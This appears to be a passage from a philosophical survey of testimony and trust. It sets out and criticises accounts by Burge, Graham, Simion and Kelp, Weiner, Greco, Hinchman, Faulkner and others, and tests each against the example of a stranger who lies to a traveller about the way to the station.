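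A community can have only so many such exceptions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adler argues that people can lie only in small doses, because frequent lying would destroy the trust that liars rely on. This is true of the language as a whole, but lies that are rare overall can still be common on a particular subject. If every car dealer lied about mileage, buyers would stop believing them about it. Buyers and dealers would still speak English, and "forty thousand miles" would still mean forty thousand miles. Lewis's conditions allow for exceptions, so they would still hold across the population, but they would give a buyer no reason to trust a dealer. Lewis assumed a common interest, but game theorists have since studied signalling between parties whose interests are partly or wholly opposed.

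Lewis offers a partial reply in a passage that UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy 190* (2014) set for its students. He agrees that truthfulness among "decent men" is a social contract and says that it can be a convention too. A social contract is, roughly, an arrangement that leaves everyone better off than if nobody kept to it, so each person owes it to the others to do his part. A decent man therefore has a reason to direct the traveller honestly even when a lie would earn his brother a fare. But this reason comes from his decency and what he owes other people, and he could speak the language just as well without it.

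### Burge's argument from reason

In "Content Preservation" (1993), Burge defended a form of anti-reductionism that he called the Acceptance Principle: a person is entitled to accept something that is presented as true and that she finds intelligible, unless she has stronger reasons not to. His argument is unusual because he thought he could support the principle a priori, by reflecting on the nature of reason, without appealing to a common interest or to how speakers usually behave, including how often they tell the truth.

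Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliabilty of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument in detail. In outline it runs as follows:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

Burge supports the first premise by arguing that only a being that holds beliefs and intentions for reasons can be the ultimate source of a meaningful statement. (This premise is harder to apply than it was in 1993 because machines now produce intelligible text.) He supports the second by arguing that a rational being perceives, remembers, reasons and corrects its mistakes, so most of its beliefs should be true. It also would not make assertions about matters outside its competence. Each sign is prima facie, meaning that other evidence can override it.

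Graham notes that the argument would apply equally to a Martian or an intelligent blob, since nothing in it is specific to human beings. For that reason Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, thinks that only Burge's kind of anti-reductionism can deal with an alien who seems to write English.

On Graham's reading, Burge holds that a hearer is entitled to her belief if her capacity for understanding and accepting what people say is working properly and is reliable in normal conditions, which are roughly those in which humans evolved the capacity and each of us learned to talk. Burge does not claim that speakers are reliable everywhere. A traveller who arrives in a town of habitual liars has left normal conditions, but she keeps her entitlement if she has no reason to suspect this, just as someone whose eyes work well is entitled to believe what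 she sees in a skilfully built illusion. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that Burge's argument would work just as well in a world where most speakers were unreliable, and that it is implausible that hearers in every possible world are entitled to trust speakers. The appeal to normal conditions answers part of this objection, but only if speakers really are reliable in those conditions. Burge therefore has to show that rational speakers tend to say what is true as well as believe it.

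The taxi driver's brother is a problem for this claim. He is perfectly rational and knows where the station is, but he also uses his reason to get what he wants. Here he wants a fare for his brother, and lying is an efficient way to get it. It is therefore unclear why his being rational should suggest that he is telling the truth.

Burge raised this objection himself. He replied that one function of reason, which he called "transpersonal", is to present the truth regardless of anybody's personal interests. A man who lies for gain may be acting rationally all things considered, but his lie sets his practical aims against this function. Burge called the result "a disunity among functions of reason" and thought it made the liar less than fully rational. A hearer may presume that a rational speaker is not irrational in any respect unless she has evidence that he is. She may therefore presume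 that he is sincere.

Burge argued that reason has this function by pointing out that evidence supports the same conclusion whatever anyone would like to be true. Graham illustrates this with two scientists who stand to win a prize for opposite results of the same experiment. Once the result is in, both have the same reason to believe it, whoever wins. He also describes a wife who has plenty of evidence that her husband is having an affair but persuades herself that he is overworked. She may be happier for it, and her marriage may survive, but there is still something irrational about her belief.

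Graham accepts all of this but argues that it does not show what Burge needs. The examples concern what people should believe, so they show at most that reason has the function of giving each person the truth for her own use. Graham calls this an impersonal function. The examples do not show that reason also has the function of passing the truth on to others. We don't believe things at will, but asserting is an action, and we choose actions by weighing practical reasons. In a comparison Graham borrows from the philosopher David Owens, Phillip believes something against the evidence because it suits him, and so falls short of full rationality. Susan naps because she wants to rest more than she wants to walk in the park, which is not irrational. Burge has to treat the liar as like Phillip, but Graham thinks the liar may be more like Susan.

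Graham seems to be right about this. The taxi driver's brother believes, on excellent evidence, that the station is round the corner. He says that it is four miles away so that his brother will get the fare. He treats the traveller badly, but it is hard to find any mistake in his reasoning.

Burge's best response would probably start from the fact that assertions normally express beliefs. If reason aims at truth in belief, perhaps it also aims at truth in the statements that express belief. Graham finds this argument suggestive but replies that assertions are still actions. An owner with a motive could cover a thermometer's display, even though the display normally expresses the thermometer's reading.

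Even if reason did have the function of telling other people the truth, it might not perform that function reliably. Similarly, rabbits have a mechanism for detecting danger, but Graham points out that it may make them run more often when there is no danger than when there is. The mechanism has still kept rabbits alive, because running unnecessarily does them much less harm than failing to notice a fox.

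Graham's other objection concerns competence. The passer-by knows where the station is because he has seen it, so his testimony is only as reliable as his eyesight. In the 1990s Burge thought it was knowable a priori that perception is reliable in normal conditions, but he had given up this view by 2003. If the reliability of perception depends on contingent facts, it is hard to see how reflection alone could establish the reliability of reports based on perception. Burge has since noted that rational beings can use reason to correct what they perceive, and he calls the question of whether this is enough a "complex and deep issue".

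Graham still accepts the Acceptance Principle and agrees that most speakers are sincere. He doubts only that their sincerity follows from the nature of reason, and suggests that it may depend instead on contingent facts about human social life. Adler reports that Burge himself wrote that "lying for the fun of it is a form of craziness", which is a good reason to expect honesty from people who have nothing to gain by lying. But whether a speaker has something to gain depends on his circumstances, and his ability to speak intelligibly is no evidence either way.

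### What understanding justifies

A shared language more obviously helps the traveller understand what the passer-by said than judge whether it is true. In *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Graham (2018) separates two principles in Burge's work. The Understanding Principle gives the traveller a right to move from seeming to understand the passer-by to believing that he said the station is second left. The Acceptance Principle gives her a right to go on to believe that it is second left. If she and the passer-by use words in the same way, this directly supports her belief about what he said, but it supports her belief about the station only if there is also some reason to think he said something true.

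Even the belief that she has understood him depends on more than knowing what words mean. Burge distinguishes comprehension, which is grasping words that mean the same on every occasion, from interpretation, which is using the setting to work out the rest. The traveller comprehends "left" and "church" almost automatically, but she has to interpret him to know which church he means and where to start counting. Burge once argued that a hearer's entitlement to believe that someone has asserted something could sometimes be a priori. By 2011 he had concluded that it is always empirical, though he still held that reason explains why testimony is reliable.

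Peet (2015), in *Testimony, Context, and Miscommunication*, complains that writers on testimony usually assume the hearer has understood what the speaker said and ask only whether she should believe it. Sanford Goldberg is an exception. In a 2007 book, he asked what entitles people to assume they have understood a stranger, using the example of someone asking for directions in the street. The philosopher Endre Begby disputes his answer and sets out both sides in *Lexical Norms, Language Comprehension, and the Epistemology of Testimony*.

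Goldberg suggests that a hearer understands a stranger by taking his sentence to mean what it would mean if she said it herself, adjusting for words such as "I" and "here". This method is quick and needs no knowledge of the speaker, but it works only if his words mean what hers would. Goldberg argues that only public linguistic norms can plausibly explain why they do. These are rules of the language that fix what a word means for everyone who uses it, including people who have not fully mastered it.

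Davidson would have given a simpler explanation. English speakers use words in much the same way, and the traveller has seen this many times, so she can expect the next speaker to do the same. Goldberg replies that this uniformity still has to be explained. If it exists only because people correct and disapprove of unusual usage, then it is a matter of luck whether this stranger has been corrected enough. Goldberg thinks such luck is incompatible with the reliability that knowledge requires.

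Begby answers that norms do not remove the luck. A norm can exist even if hardly anybody follows it, so a rule for using "left" does not make it likely that the passer-by uses the word correctly. He must also have learned the rule, presumably by being corrected by other people, which is the process Goldberg considered too chancy.

Goldberg defends the view by distinguishing what a sentence means in the language from what the speaker means by it. A speaker who has not mastered a word may mean something different from what his sentence means, but the norms still fix the sentence's meaning, and the hearer is entitled to think she has understood that meaning. Begby argues that this saves the account of understanding by disconnecting it from testimony. A speaker vouches for what he takes his words to mean, and if he is confused about a word, he is not a reliable source of statements that use it.

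Begby's example is a man called Gus, who knows that peanuts are legumes and that legumes are not nuts. Gus brings peanut brownies to his daughter's daycare and announces that they contain no nuts. He is honest, and he knows more botany than most of the other parents. Anyone who takes his sentence in its ordinary sense will believe something false, and a child with an allergy could die. Goldberg could say that the norms of English make Gus's statement false and that the other parents would be right to blame him. Begby agrees that they would blame him, but points out that this doesn't make Gus reliable when he uses the word "nuts".

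Begby is persuasive about what norms cannot explain, but less so when he says that what matters in testimony is always what the speaker meant. A parent who hears Gus's announcement needs to know whether the brownies are safe, and she relies on "nuts" having its ordinary meaning at a daycare, whatever Gus has in mind. It seems more accurate to say that testimony works well when the speaker's meaning matches the ordinary one. The two nearly always match for a word like "left", so whichever philosopher is right about why, the traveller can be fairly confident that she has understood the passer-by.

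Begby proposes instead that people follow common usage because they want to learn from one another and to have others believe what they say. He notes that when a man complains of arthritis in his thigh, we usually tell him that arthritis occurs only in the joints. Learning this fact about the disease also corrects his use of the word. But the taxi driver's brother has the same reason to speak standard English, since his lie will earn a fare only if the traveller takes "four miles" to mean four miles.

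## The view that the norms of assertion are enough

The taxi driver's brother speaks perfect English and reasons well, but he breaks a norm of assertion when he tells the traveller that the station is four miles away. Anyone who overheard him and knew the way would think he shouldn't have said it. Several philosophers think that such norms, unlike a shared language, can justify the traveller in believing a stranger, because they require the stranger to be honest and careful.

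Philosophers disagree about what the norm of assertion requires. The knowledge norm permits a speaker to assert only what he knows, and the truth norm only what is true. If an honest commuter who has caught the same train for twenty years doesn't know that the station moved last night, and tells the traveller to take the second left, he has broken both. Defenders of the knowledge norm usually excuse him, though, because he reasonably thought he knew. He hasn't broken the justification norm, which permits a speaker to assert whatever he has good grounds to believe.

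A well-known argument for the knowledge norm concerns a man who tells a friend that her lottery ticket did not win, based only on the odds. He has excellent grounds and is almost certainly right, yet many philosophers think he should not have said it, apparently because he did not know it. Weiner, in *A Credibility-Backed Norm for Testimony*, reports C. R. Johnson's suggestion that the man was merely rude, since his friend already knew the odds. Turri, in *Prospects and Horizons*, regards the dispute as settled in favour of knowledge. In experiments he reviews, people's judgements about what somebody should say depended heavily on whether it was true and whether the person knew it. He also points out that the norm seems to apply to each assertion separately, since it would be silly to answer the objection "You don't know that" by saying that you know most of the things you say.

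If everyone obeyed the knowledge norm, the traveller could believe whatever anyone asserted to her, since nobody can know something false. But Turri's experiments concern what people think speakers should say, and people often fail to do what they think they should. Graham complains in *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms* that most of the literature on the norm of assertion does not ask whether speakers follow it. Many of these writers seem not to mind if speakers routinely break the norm, as drivers break the speed limit on most highways in Southern California.

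### Arguing from the rule alone

Sanford Goldberg has tried to derive the hearer's right to believe from the norm of assertion. Nicola (2023) summarises the argument in *Testimony as Joint Activity*. Anyone who testifies makes an assertion, and an assertion is proper only if the speaker's knowledge or evidence meets a certain standard. Everybody knows this, so a speaker who asserts something presents himself as meeting the standard, and this gives the hearer a reason to believe him. The difficulty with the last step is that the taxi driver's brother also presents himself as meeting the standard when he lies, and his lie wouldn't work otherwise.

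Nicola goes further and argues that norms can justify a hearer's belief by themselves. He compares testimony to a four-way stop. A driver there expects the others to yield because there are rules about who yields, even though she has no evidence about them and may not trust them. Similarly, a woman who asks a stranger for the nearest Starbucks may believe his answer because collaborative norms govern their exchange. These norms require both people to contribute what the exchange needs. They concern believing what someone says rather than what a speaker may say. On this view, a hearer may believe a complete stranger unless she has a reason not to.

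Nicola does not require the speaker to be reliable. In one of his examples, Aaliyah, who has just begun to study birds, tells Remy that the bird in front of them is a house finch. She is not yet good at telling species apart, and Remy knows too little about birds to notice a mistake. Nicola thinks Remy is still justified in believing her.

This may describe what people owe each other in conversation, but it doesn't address the objective half of the source problem, because it gives no reason to think that speakers are reliable. The comparison with driving also seems to count against Nicola. A driver can reasonably expect others to yield at a junction because drivers mostly do. In a city where drivers ignored the rule, it would be foolish to pull out just because the rule existed.

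### Graham on honesty as a social norm

Graham tries to show that people do mostly follow the norm. He adapts a definition from the philosopher Philip Pettit, on which a regularity in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation is a social norm to the extent that

1. members conform to it, and this is common knowledge;
2. members believe that everyone ought to conform and disapprove of those who do not, and this is also common knowledge;
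3. their approval and disapproval help to ensure that nearly everyone conforms.

A social norm is a practice that people both generally follow and insist on. Most people eat breakfast, but it isn't a social norm because nobody insists on it. Regular exercise isn't one either, because many people avoid it even though everybody recommends it. Social norms also differ from conventions in Lewis's sense, which people keep because it suits them to do what others are doing. In *Social Knowledge and Social Norms*, Graham follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in holding that people are often tempted to break social norms, which is why such norms need enforcement. This makes social norms better suited than conventions to explaining honesty between people whose interests differ.

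Graham describes two ways in which disapproval gets people to follow norms. One is punishment. People refuse to help those who break a norm, avoid them and gossip about them, and the thought of what others would say is often enough to deter someone. The other is internalisation. Children learn norms from their parents and others, and come to want to follow them for their own sake. An adult who has internalised a norm feels guilt or shame at breaking it, even if nobody finds out.

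He argues that truth-telling is a social norm of this kind, or more exactly two norms. One is to give people information they need if you have it, and the other is never to give false or misleading information. His evidence is everyday experience. We teach children to be honest, feel betrayed when someone deceives us, and are embarrassed when we learn that we gave somebody bad directions. In *Norms of Trust*, Faulkner also argues that, roughly speaking, telling the truth is a social norm.

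The norm applies to honest mistakes as well as lies. You must have true information to give it to others, so Graham argues that anyone who wants to comply should believe things only on adequate evidence, and sometimes has to go and find out. For example, a teacher who cannot answer a student's question promises to look up the answer by next week. This should make speakers more careful, but the commuter could not have discovered through ordinary care that his station had moved overnight.

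On Graham's account, the hearer has to understand what the speaker said and screen it for signs that he is untrustworthy. Simion and Kelp call these two parts comprehension and filtering. The hearer is entitled to her belief if she forms it by a process that has the function of reliably producing true beliefs and is working properly. She doesn't need an argument that the speaker is honest, or to know that there is a norm.

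The hearer need not care about honesty to be told the truth. Graham argues in *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms* (2012) that a speaker who has internalised the norm of telling the truth would follow it even with someone whose brain injury had left him indifferent to whether people were truthful. Similarly, parents tell small children the truth out of care for them, even if the children don't expect it. Graham concludes that the speaker's motive makes testimony reliable, against Faulkner's view that the hearer's trust is fundamental.

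On this account, the traveller can expect an honest answer from a stranger. In Graham's nearly identical example, someone asks him the way to a bookshop, and he points in the right direction without considering how he might benefit, even if he will never see the person again. Punishment can hardly explain this, since a stranger who leaves town cannot shun him or damage his reputation. Graham says he does it because he has internalised the norm.

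Graham therefore faces a problem, because Bicchieri, whose theory he uses, gives internalisation a smaller role. In her view, people follow a social norm mainly because they believe others think they ought to, and because they expect rewards for complying and penalties if they don't. She accepts that people often come to value what a norm stands for, but thinks personal values frequently fail to move them without social pressure. If she is right, the norm should be weakest on an empty street with a visitor who is about to leave. There is also evidence that people depart from social norms when enough money is at stake.

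A norm of honesty might also leave strangers out. Graham admits that his two norms are probably too general to be the actual norms of any community, since real norms are restricted by subject, place and the status of the people involved. A community's norm might, for example, require honesty only toward its own members. Pigden's imagined community, whose members habitually lie to outsiders about their religion, could satisfy all three of Pettit's conditions for the norm "tell each other the truth". Even if truth-telling is a very general norm "spanning all groups", as Bicchieri says in a remark Graham quotes, it does not follow that any group's norm protects visitors.

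Simion and Kelp object to the filter. Graham does not require people to filter what they see before they trust their eyes. He treats testimony differently because people often lie, which makes unfiltered testimony less reliable than perception. The filter is supposed to narrow that gap, but it can hardly do so if people are barely better than chance at spotting lies. A filter that relied on the speaker's motives or the plausibility of his statement might do better, but it still would not help when a plain-looking man gives a plausible answer. In his later paper, Graham says only that the right to accept what people say is compatible with filters, and that anti-reductionists often recommend them.

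### Norms that make lying expensive

Simion and Kelp keep the social norm but explain compliance by the norm's effect on the speaker's interests. Whether or not he has internalised the norm, he risks punishment if he breaks it, from people who get some satisfaction from punishing him, and he gains approval and a good reputation if he keeps it. Complying is therefore rational by default, and he needs an unusually strong reason to do otherwise. A man whose life is in danger may well lie, but few people asked for directions are in that position.

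They then argue that because the norm makes telling the truth the default for speakers, believing is the default for hearers. If speakers were normally permitted to say whatever suited them, hearers should not believe them without further reasons. Given the norm, the traveller may believe a complete stranger without reasons to trust him and without filtering what he says, unless she has a defeater.

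Simion and Kelp compare her to a pedestrian who crosses the road on a green light. The pedestrian is entitled to cross because drivers reliably stop when their own light is red, and she does not have to know that they will. Children cross on green too, though they may be too young to understand why it is safe. Unlike Nicola's driver, this pedestrian relies on other people obeying the rule, not merely on the rule's existence.

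The comparison works less well for lying to strangers, because drivers have strong reasons of their own to stop. A driver who ignores a red light may be hit by a lorry, and a camera may record his number plate. The passer-by who misdirects the traveller risks much less. Suppose a lie would earn him £10, but would cost him £40 in lost goodwill if people whose opinion matters to him heard of it. If he lies to a neighbour, there is an even chance that they will hear, so the lie costs him £20 on average and he does better to be honest. The traveller will certainly discover the lie, but there may be only one chance in fifty that she tells any of those people. Lying to her would then cost him 80p on average and leave him £9.20 better off.

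Simion and Kelp could reply that guilt also gives people a reason not to lie. If lying to a visitor would make the man feel £10 worse, he has no reason to do it. Many people probably would feel that guilty, but then Simion and Kelp's account, like Graham's, has to rely on internalised norms when the speaker is a complete stranger. Their argument also needs more than the claim that honesty is the permissible default. Solving the objective half of the source problem requires people to be honest most of the time, and Simion and Kelp support this by claiming that the social consequences of lying are usually bad enough to deter it. They do not estimate how bad those consequences are for people who will never meet again.

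### Losing credibility

Weiner identifies a negative consequence of false testimony that does not depend on anyone's guilt or anger. He separates a norm's content, which is what it requires, from its "bite", which is the kind of norm it is and the penalty for breaking it. A rule against wearing white after the first Monday in September has the same content whether the penalty is a five-dollar fine or five years in prison. Philosophers who collect examples of proper and improper assertions may discover a norm's content, but not its bite.

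On Weiner's account, the penalty for saying something false is a loss of credibility. Either the speaker did not believe what he said, which suggests he is insincere, or he was mistaken, which suggests he is not competent on the subject. A mistake also suggests that he lacks what Weiner calls circumspection, the habit of speaking only about things one is competent to judge. In each case hearers have less reason to believe him next time, often on other subjects too, and they will believe him less if they respond correctly to their evidence.

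Not every bad consequence is a penalty. A man who wrecks his car can no longer drive it, but nobody has punished him. Weiner gives two conditions that together suffice for a norm to carry a penalty. First, when someone performs an act of a given type that lacks the required property, it must be appropriate to deprive him of some power. Second, people who perform acts of that type must typically intend to go on using that power. False testimony meets both conditions, because it is appropriate for hearers to believe the speaker less afterwards, and people who testify nearly always want others to believe them again.

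Weiner leaves open whether the norm requires testimony to be true or only justified. The commuter formed his belief about the station sensibly, so his mistake is little reason to doubt what he says tomorrow. This favours requiring only justification. But hearers can usually find out whether a statement was false more easily than they can find out what evidence the speaker had, which favours requiring truth.

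Weiner does not claim that people generally follow the norm, and he contrasts his account with Graham's on this point. A norm can exist even if people rarely enforce it, just as police brutality remains illegal where courts seldom convict officers of it. His account therefore gives the traveller no assurance that a stranger will be honest.

She cannot apply the penalty either. The stranger may have lied to a hundred visitors before her without her hearing about it. Weiner considers two views of justification. If it depends only on the evidence she has, she is justified in believing the man, and the norm has no penalty for him here. If it depends on how reliable he really is, she ought to believe him less, but nobody could blame her for failing to. Either way, he can go on deceiving visitors. A speaker's record can sometimes affect people who have never met him, because a journalist or professor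 who is often wrong may lose the position that makes people listen, but the passer-by has no such position to lose.

Turri uses the loss of reputation to explain why people obey the knowledge norm as much as they do. He starts with animal signals, which are often dishonest. In some species, more than two-thirds of predator alarm calls are false, often made just to scare others away from food. Some signals, such as the deep croak of a large toad, are hard to fake. When a signal is easy to fake, animals may punish those that misuse it. In some sparrow species, darker feathers on the head and throat indicate higher rank. When researchers dyed low-ranking birds to look dominant, other birds attacked them nearly four times as often.

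Vervet monkeys punish false signals by ignoring them. If one vervet keeps giving false leopard alarms, the others eventually stop responding to its leopard alarms but still respond when it warns of an eagle. Turri thinks people maintain the knowledge norm in a similar way. They ask speakers how they know, check some of the answers, and put less trust in those who were wrong. Three- and four-year-olds already keep track of who has been accurate.

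This is a plausible account of honesty among people who meet repeatedly. But vervets that ignore a caller have heard its earlier alarms, and the traveller has no such history with the passer-by. She can still use the part of the practice that doesn't depend on history, by asking "Are you sure?" or "Do you live here?" These questions would probably expose someone who was guessing, but they might not expose the taxi driver's brother, who can truthfully answer that he has lived here all his life.

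### Greco's dilemma

So far each account has applied one policy to all speakers. Greco (2015), in *Testimonial Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, argues that any such policy will make knowledge from testimony either too easy or too hard. Simion and Kelp set out his argument with four cases:

- An FBI agent questions a murder suspect.
- A used-car salesman tells a customer that a car is in mint condition.
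- A teacher tells a pupil that two plus two is four.
- A mother tells her child that the family is moving to Norway.

If hearers never need independent reasons to trust a speaker, an agent can learn that a suspect is innocent simply because the suspect says so. But if they always need such reasons, a child cannot learn from her mother that the family is moving. Greco avoids this dilemma by denying that the same rule must apply in every case.

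His proposal rests on two tasks a community has: acquiring information from outside and distributing it to the members who need it. Greco (2020), in *The Framework Presented*, argues that a well-designed community would have different norms for these tasks. Members who acquire information act as gatekeepers and must keep falsehoods out, so they need positive reasons to trust their sources. When members pass on information the community already has, the priority is to get it quickly to those who need it, so hearers may simply believe what they are told. The agent and the car buyer are gatekeepers, while the pupil and the child receive what their communities already know.

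This does not yet explain why members of a community should be honest with each other. Simion and Kelp suggest an answer on Greco's behalf. Members share some practical interests, and false beliefs lead people to damage those interests. A mother who wants her family to be ready for the move has a good reason not to tell her child that they are staying.

Greco's prediction about a stranger depends on who belongs to the community. Croce (2022), in *On testimonial knowledge and its functions*, quotes Greco's definition of a community as a group of agents who share "information-dependent practical tasks" and norms for managing the information those tasks require. If everybody who uses the country's railways forms a community, the passer-by is distributing what other members know, and the traveller may believe him. If the community is the town, the traveller is an outsider and needs reasons to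 believe him. Croce allows that the boundaries might vary with the context, but objects that wide and narrow readings give opposite answers about the same conversation. Greco also holds that passing on knowledge is easy between friends or between a carer and a child, and impossible amid suspicion and competition, but an ordinary encounter in the street fits neither description.

Croce also gives cases where the boundaries are clear but the answer still seems wrong. James is hosting a poker night when a woman he has never met rings the bell and says her name is Liv. She brings new information from outside the group, so by Greco's rule James needs evidence before he can learn her name from her, but surely he can believe her without it. Croce concedes that a reductionist can explain this too, since people hardly ever lie about their names. In another case, a surgeon tells an oncologist at the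 same hospital that a patient needs no chemotherapy. They belong to the same community, yet she should not accept this without evidence that he is a good judge of treatment after surgery, which is more her speciality than his.

People also belong to several communities at once. In Croce's third case, an estate agent called Chloe hears from a colleague that people from a certain region dislike long negotiations, and she passes this on to her partner, who is about to negotiate with traders from there. As a member of the firm, she may believe her colleague without checking, but as the person who brings the information into her family, she is supposed to have checked it, so she breaks the stricter rule if she follows the easier one.

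### Explaining the cases by defeaters

Simion and Kelp think that an anti-reductionist can explain Greco's four cases without dividing people into communities. They first reverse the case of the mother. Suppose a small child tells her mother that the closure principle for knowledge holds. This principle says, roughly, that if you know something and correctly deduce something else from it, you know that too. Mother and child still belong to the same community, so Greco's rule allows the mother to believe the child without further reasons, but clearly she should not. Or suppose your doctor tells you a tumour is benign while blushing, sweating heavily and looking away. She belongs to your community and is the expert, but you would be wrong to take her word for it.

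Greco can deal with both cases by adding that a defeater removes the right to believe. The child's age is a defeater for her statement about closure, and the doctor's behaviour is a defeater for hers. But Simion and Kelp point out that defeaters then explain the original cases as well. The agent knows that the man is a suspect, and the customer knows that the man sells used cars, so both have a defeater and need reasons strong enough to overcome it. The pupil and the child have no defeater, so they may believe what they hear. This one rule explains all four cases without appealing to communities.

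The rule also explains what kind of reasons the agent needs. Knowing that the suspect is usually truthful, even about crimes, would not be enough, because the suspect has an excellent motive to lie on this occasion. The agent needs evidence that addresses that motive, such as a camera recording that supports the alibi. Croce defends the same solution and adds that a witness with no motive to lie may still give the police a defeater, since stress and leading questions can distort an honest person's memory.

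Simion and Kelp seem to me too quick to treat the doctor's blushing and sweating as an obvious defeater, given that they reject Graham's filter because people are so bad at spotting lies. They could say that the doctor is one of the few people whose lies are plain to everyone, or that misleading evidence can still be a reason for doubt. Both answers are reasonable, but neither gives the hearer much guidance about a doctor who merely looks uncomfortable.

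A reductionist might also object that the customer can distrust the salesman only because she already knows something about people who sell used cars. That is true, but both sides allow such knowledge to count against a speaker. They still disagree about speakers about whom the hearer knows nothing relevant. Greco's four cases cannot test this, because in each of them the hearer knows the speaker's role in her life or in the conversation.

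Simion and Kelp's rule clearly allows the traveller to believe a complete stranger, because she has no defeater. But a defeater protects her only from motives that she knows about or should suspect. Suppose the salesman leaves his showroom, sits down beside her at the bus stop and mentions that a friend of his bought an excellent car at that showroom. She has no idea that he owns it, so the rule allows her to believe him, although he has the same reason to lie as he had indoors.

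## The view that a speaker's assurance gives a reason to believe

When the passer-by tells the traveller "Second left, past the church", he gives her his word. If the station is not there, she can blame him, but if she had followed a man with a suitcase instead, she could blame only herself. Assurance theories of testimony start from this difference. They hold that a speaker gives the hearer a reason to believe him by giving his word, and that this reason is different in kind from evidence.

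In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that a speaker makes his utterance a reason to believe by openly taking responsibility for its truth. He argues against treating statements as mere evidence by comparing them to planted clues. A detective who finds a cigarette butt in an ashtray, and then learns that somebody left it there for him to find, stops treating it as good evidence. Speakers choose their words to affect what people believe, so if words were only evidence, hearers should distrust all of them. In *Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words*, Graham (2020) replies that whether to distrust such evidence depends on why somebody produced it. A theist who thinks God arranged the evidence for the laws of nature so that people could discover them has no reason to distrust it. This is a good reply, but it leaves the traveller wondering about the passer-by's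 motives.

Graham also reconstructs how an assurance might help her. By giving his word, the passer-by gives her a right to complain if he cannot back it up. He probably would not do this without good grounds for what he said, so she can infer that he has them. A man who overhears them from a bench can infer the same, though he has no right to complain. Similarly, any driver can expect others to keep roughly to the speed limit, though only the police may enforce it. If assurance works this way, it looks very much like ordinary evidence about a speaker's incentives, and it should count for less when a complaint would not harm the speaker.

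### Telling as an invitation

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, gives a special position to the person whom the speaker addresses. Suppose a woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him that it is noon, but he does not take this as any reason to believe it. She will feel slighted, unless he merely doubts her watch. If he had overheard her telling somebody else, he could have ignored her without slighting her. Hinchman explains the difference by saying that to tell someone something is to invite them to trust you. On his analysis, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer something if and only if the hearer recognises that the speaker, in asserting it, intends

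1. that the hearer gain access to a prima facie entitlement to believe it;
2. that the hearer recognise this intention;
3. that the hearer gain access to the entitlement as a direct result of recognising it.

The hearer gains the entitlement only by accepting the invitation, that is, by trusting the speaker. A speaker can assert something without inviting trust. On this account, a passer-by who says "Second left, but don't take my word for it, check the map" still asserts that it is second left, but declines to take responsibility for the traveller's belief.

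Hinchman contrasts trusting a speaker with using him as a "truth-gauge". Peet, in *Testimonial Worth*, explains a similar contrast in terms of character. A man who always confuses left with right and always tries to mislead people will give correct directions, because his two faults cancel out. A hearer who knew this could safely follow his directions, but she would be using him like a clock she knows is an hour fast. Peet thinks that to take him at his word, she would have to see his truthfulness as expressing his character.

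### A liar's assurance

The taxi driver's brother can also give his word, looking the traveller in the eye, asking her to trust him about the four miles, and seeming hurt if she hesitates. If his assurance gives her a reason to believe him, then she can get a reason from a man who is deceiving her. *The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* calls this problem bootstrapping. If his assurance gives her no reason because he is unreliable, then her reason to believe an honest man seems to come entirely from his reliability, and not from his assurance. The paper calls this second problem redundancy.

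Hinchman avoids the first problem by accepting that a liar's assurance is worthless. He holds that trust does not entitle a hearer to believe a speaker if there is a defeater, or if the speaker is in fact untrustworthy on the subject. The traveller is therefore not entitled to believe the brother, though she cannot tell that she is not.

Hinchman answers the second problem by comparing trust in a speaker with trust in one's own memory. A man who remembers eating cereal this morning is entitled to believe that he did if his memory is reliable about such things. He needs no evidence that it is reliable, but he must be disposed to stop trusting it if he notices signs that it is not. Similarly, Hinchman thinks a speaker's reliability entitles the hearer to believe him only through her trust in him, because she has to take some responsibility for whom she relies on.

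This may explain why trust matters, but not why the hearer needs an invitation. The man on the bench and the traveller hear the same words, with the same likelihood of being true. Yet on Hinchman's view, only the man needs evidence that the speaker is trustworthy. The invitation explains why only the traveller may complain if she misses her train, but it is much less clear why it should put her in a better position to know where the station is. Faulkner (2014), in *The Moral Obligations of Trust*, calls this kind of objection a central challenge to assurance theories and credits Lackey with pressing it forcefully.

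### The testimony game

In *Knowledge on Trust* (2011), Faulkner gives his own account of why a hearer's trust matters. Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues (2012) debated the book in *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust*. Faulkner begins with the Trust Game, an economics experiment. The first player receives £10 and may pass any of it to the second player. The experimenter quadruples whatever she passes, and the second player then decides how much to give back. If she passes all £10, he could return £20 of the £40 and leave them both better off. But he has no selfish reason to return anything, so she seems to have no reason to pass him the money. In practice, many first players pass some, and some second players return some.

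Faulkner argues that testimony has the same pay-off structure. The hearer wants the truth, and the speaker wants her to believe him because this lets him influence what she thinks and does. Ideally, he would be trusted and still be free to say whatever suited him. The table uses invented numbers to rank the outcomes when a false statement would suit him.

| | He tells the truth | He says what suits him |
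|---|---|---|
| She believes him | 2 for her, 1 for him | −2 for her, 2 for him |
| She does not believe him | 0 for each | 0 for each |

If the hearer believes the speaker, he does better by saying what suits him. If she doesn't believe him, it makes no difference to him what he says. If she considers only his interests, she should expect a false statement, so she should not believe him. They then get nothing, though both would have gained if he had told the truth and she had believed him. With these numbers, she should believe him only if she thinks he is more likely than not to be telling the truth. Faulkner concludes that a hearer always needs some further reason to believe a speaker.

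The philosopher Katherine Hawley objects in the symposium that the two games are too different. A speaker who chooses to make an assertion is asking the hearer to believe him, whereas the second player in the Trust Game never asked for money. She adds that someone who never passes money on still keeps £10 each time, but someone who never believes other people will know very little. Faulkner answers that a speaker may have many reasons for making an assertion, and that it is still better to remain ignorant than to be wrong.

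How much better depends on how bad it is to be wrong. If the traveller lost only 0.5 in the table for a false belief, she would do better to follow the man's directions even if they had just a one in four chance of being right. Faulkner's argument still holds on this point, because that would give her a reason to try the second left but not a reason to think the station is there.

The table also fits the taxi driver's brother much better than it fits most passers-by, who have nothing to gain from a false answer. Faulkner can agree, but he would say that a hearer who knows that a speaker has nothing to gain already has the further reason she needs.

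### Trust as the further reason

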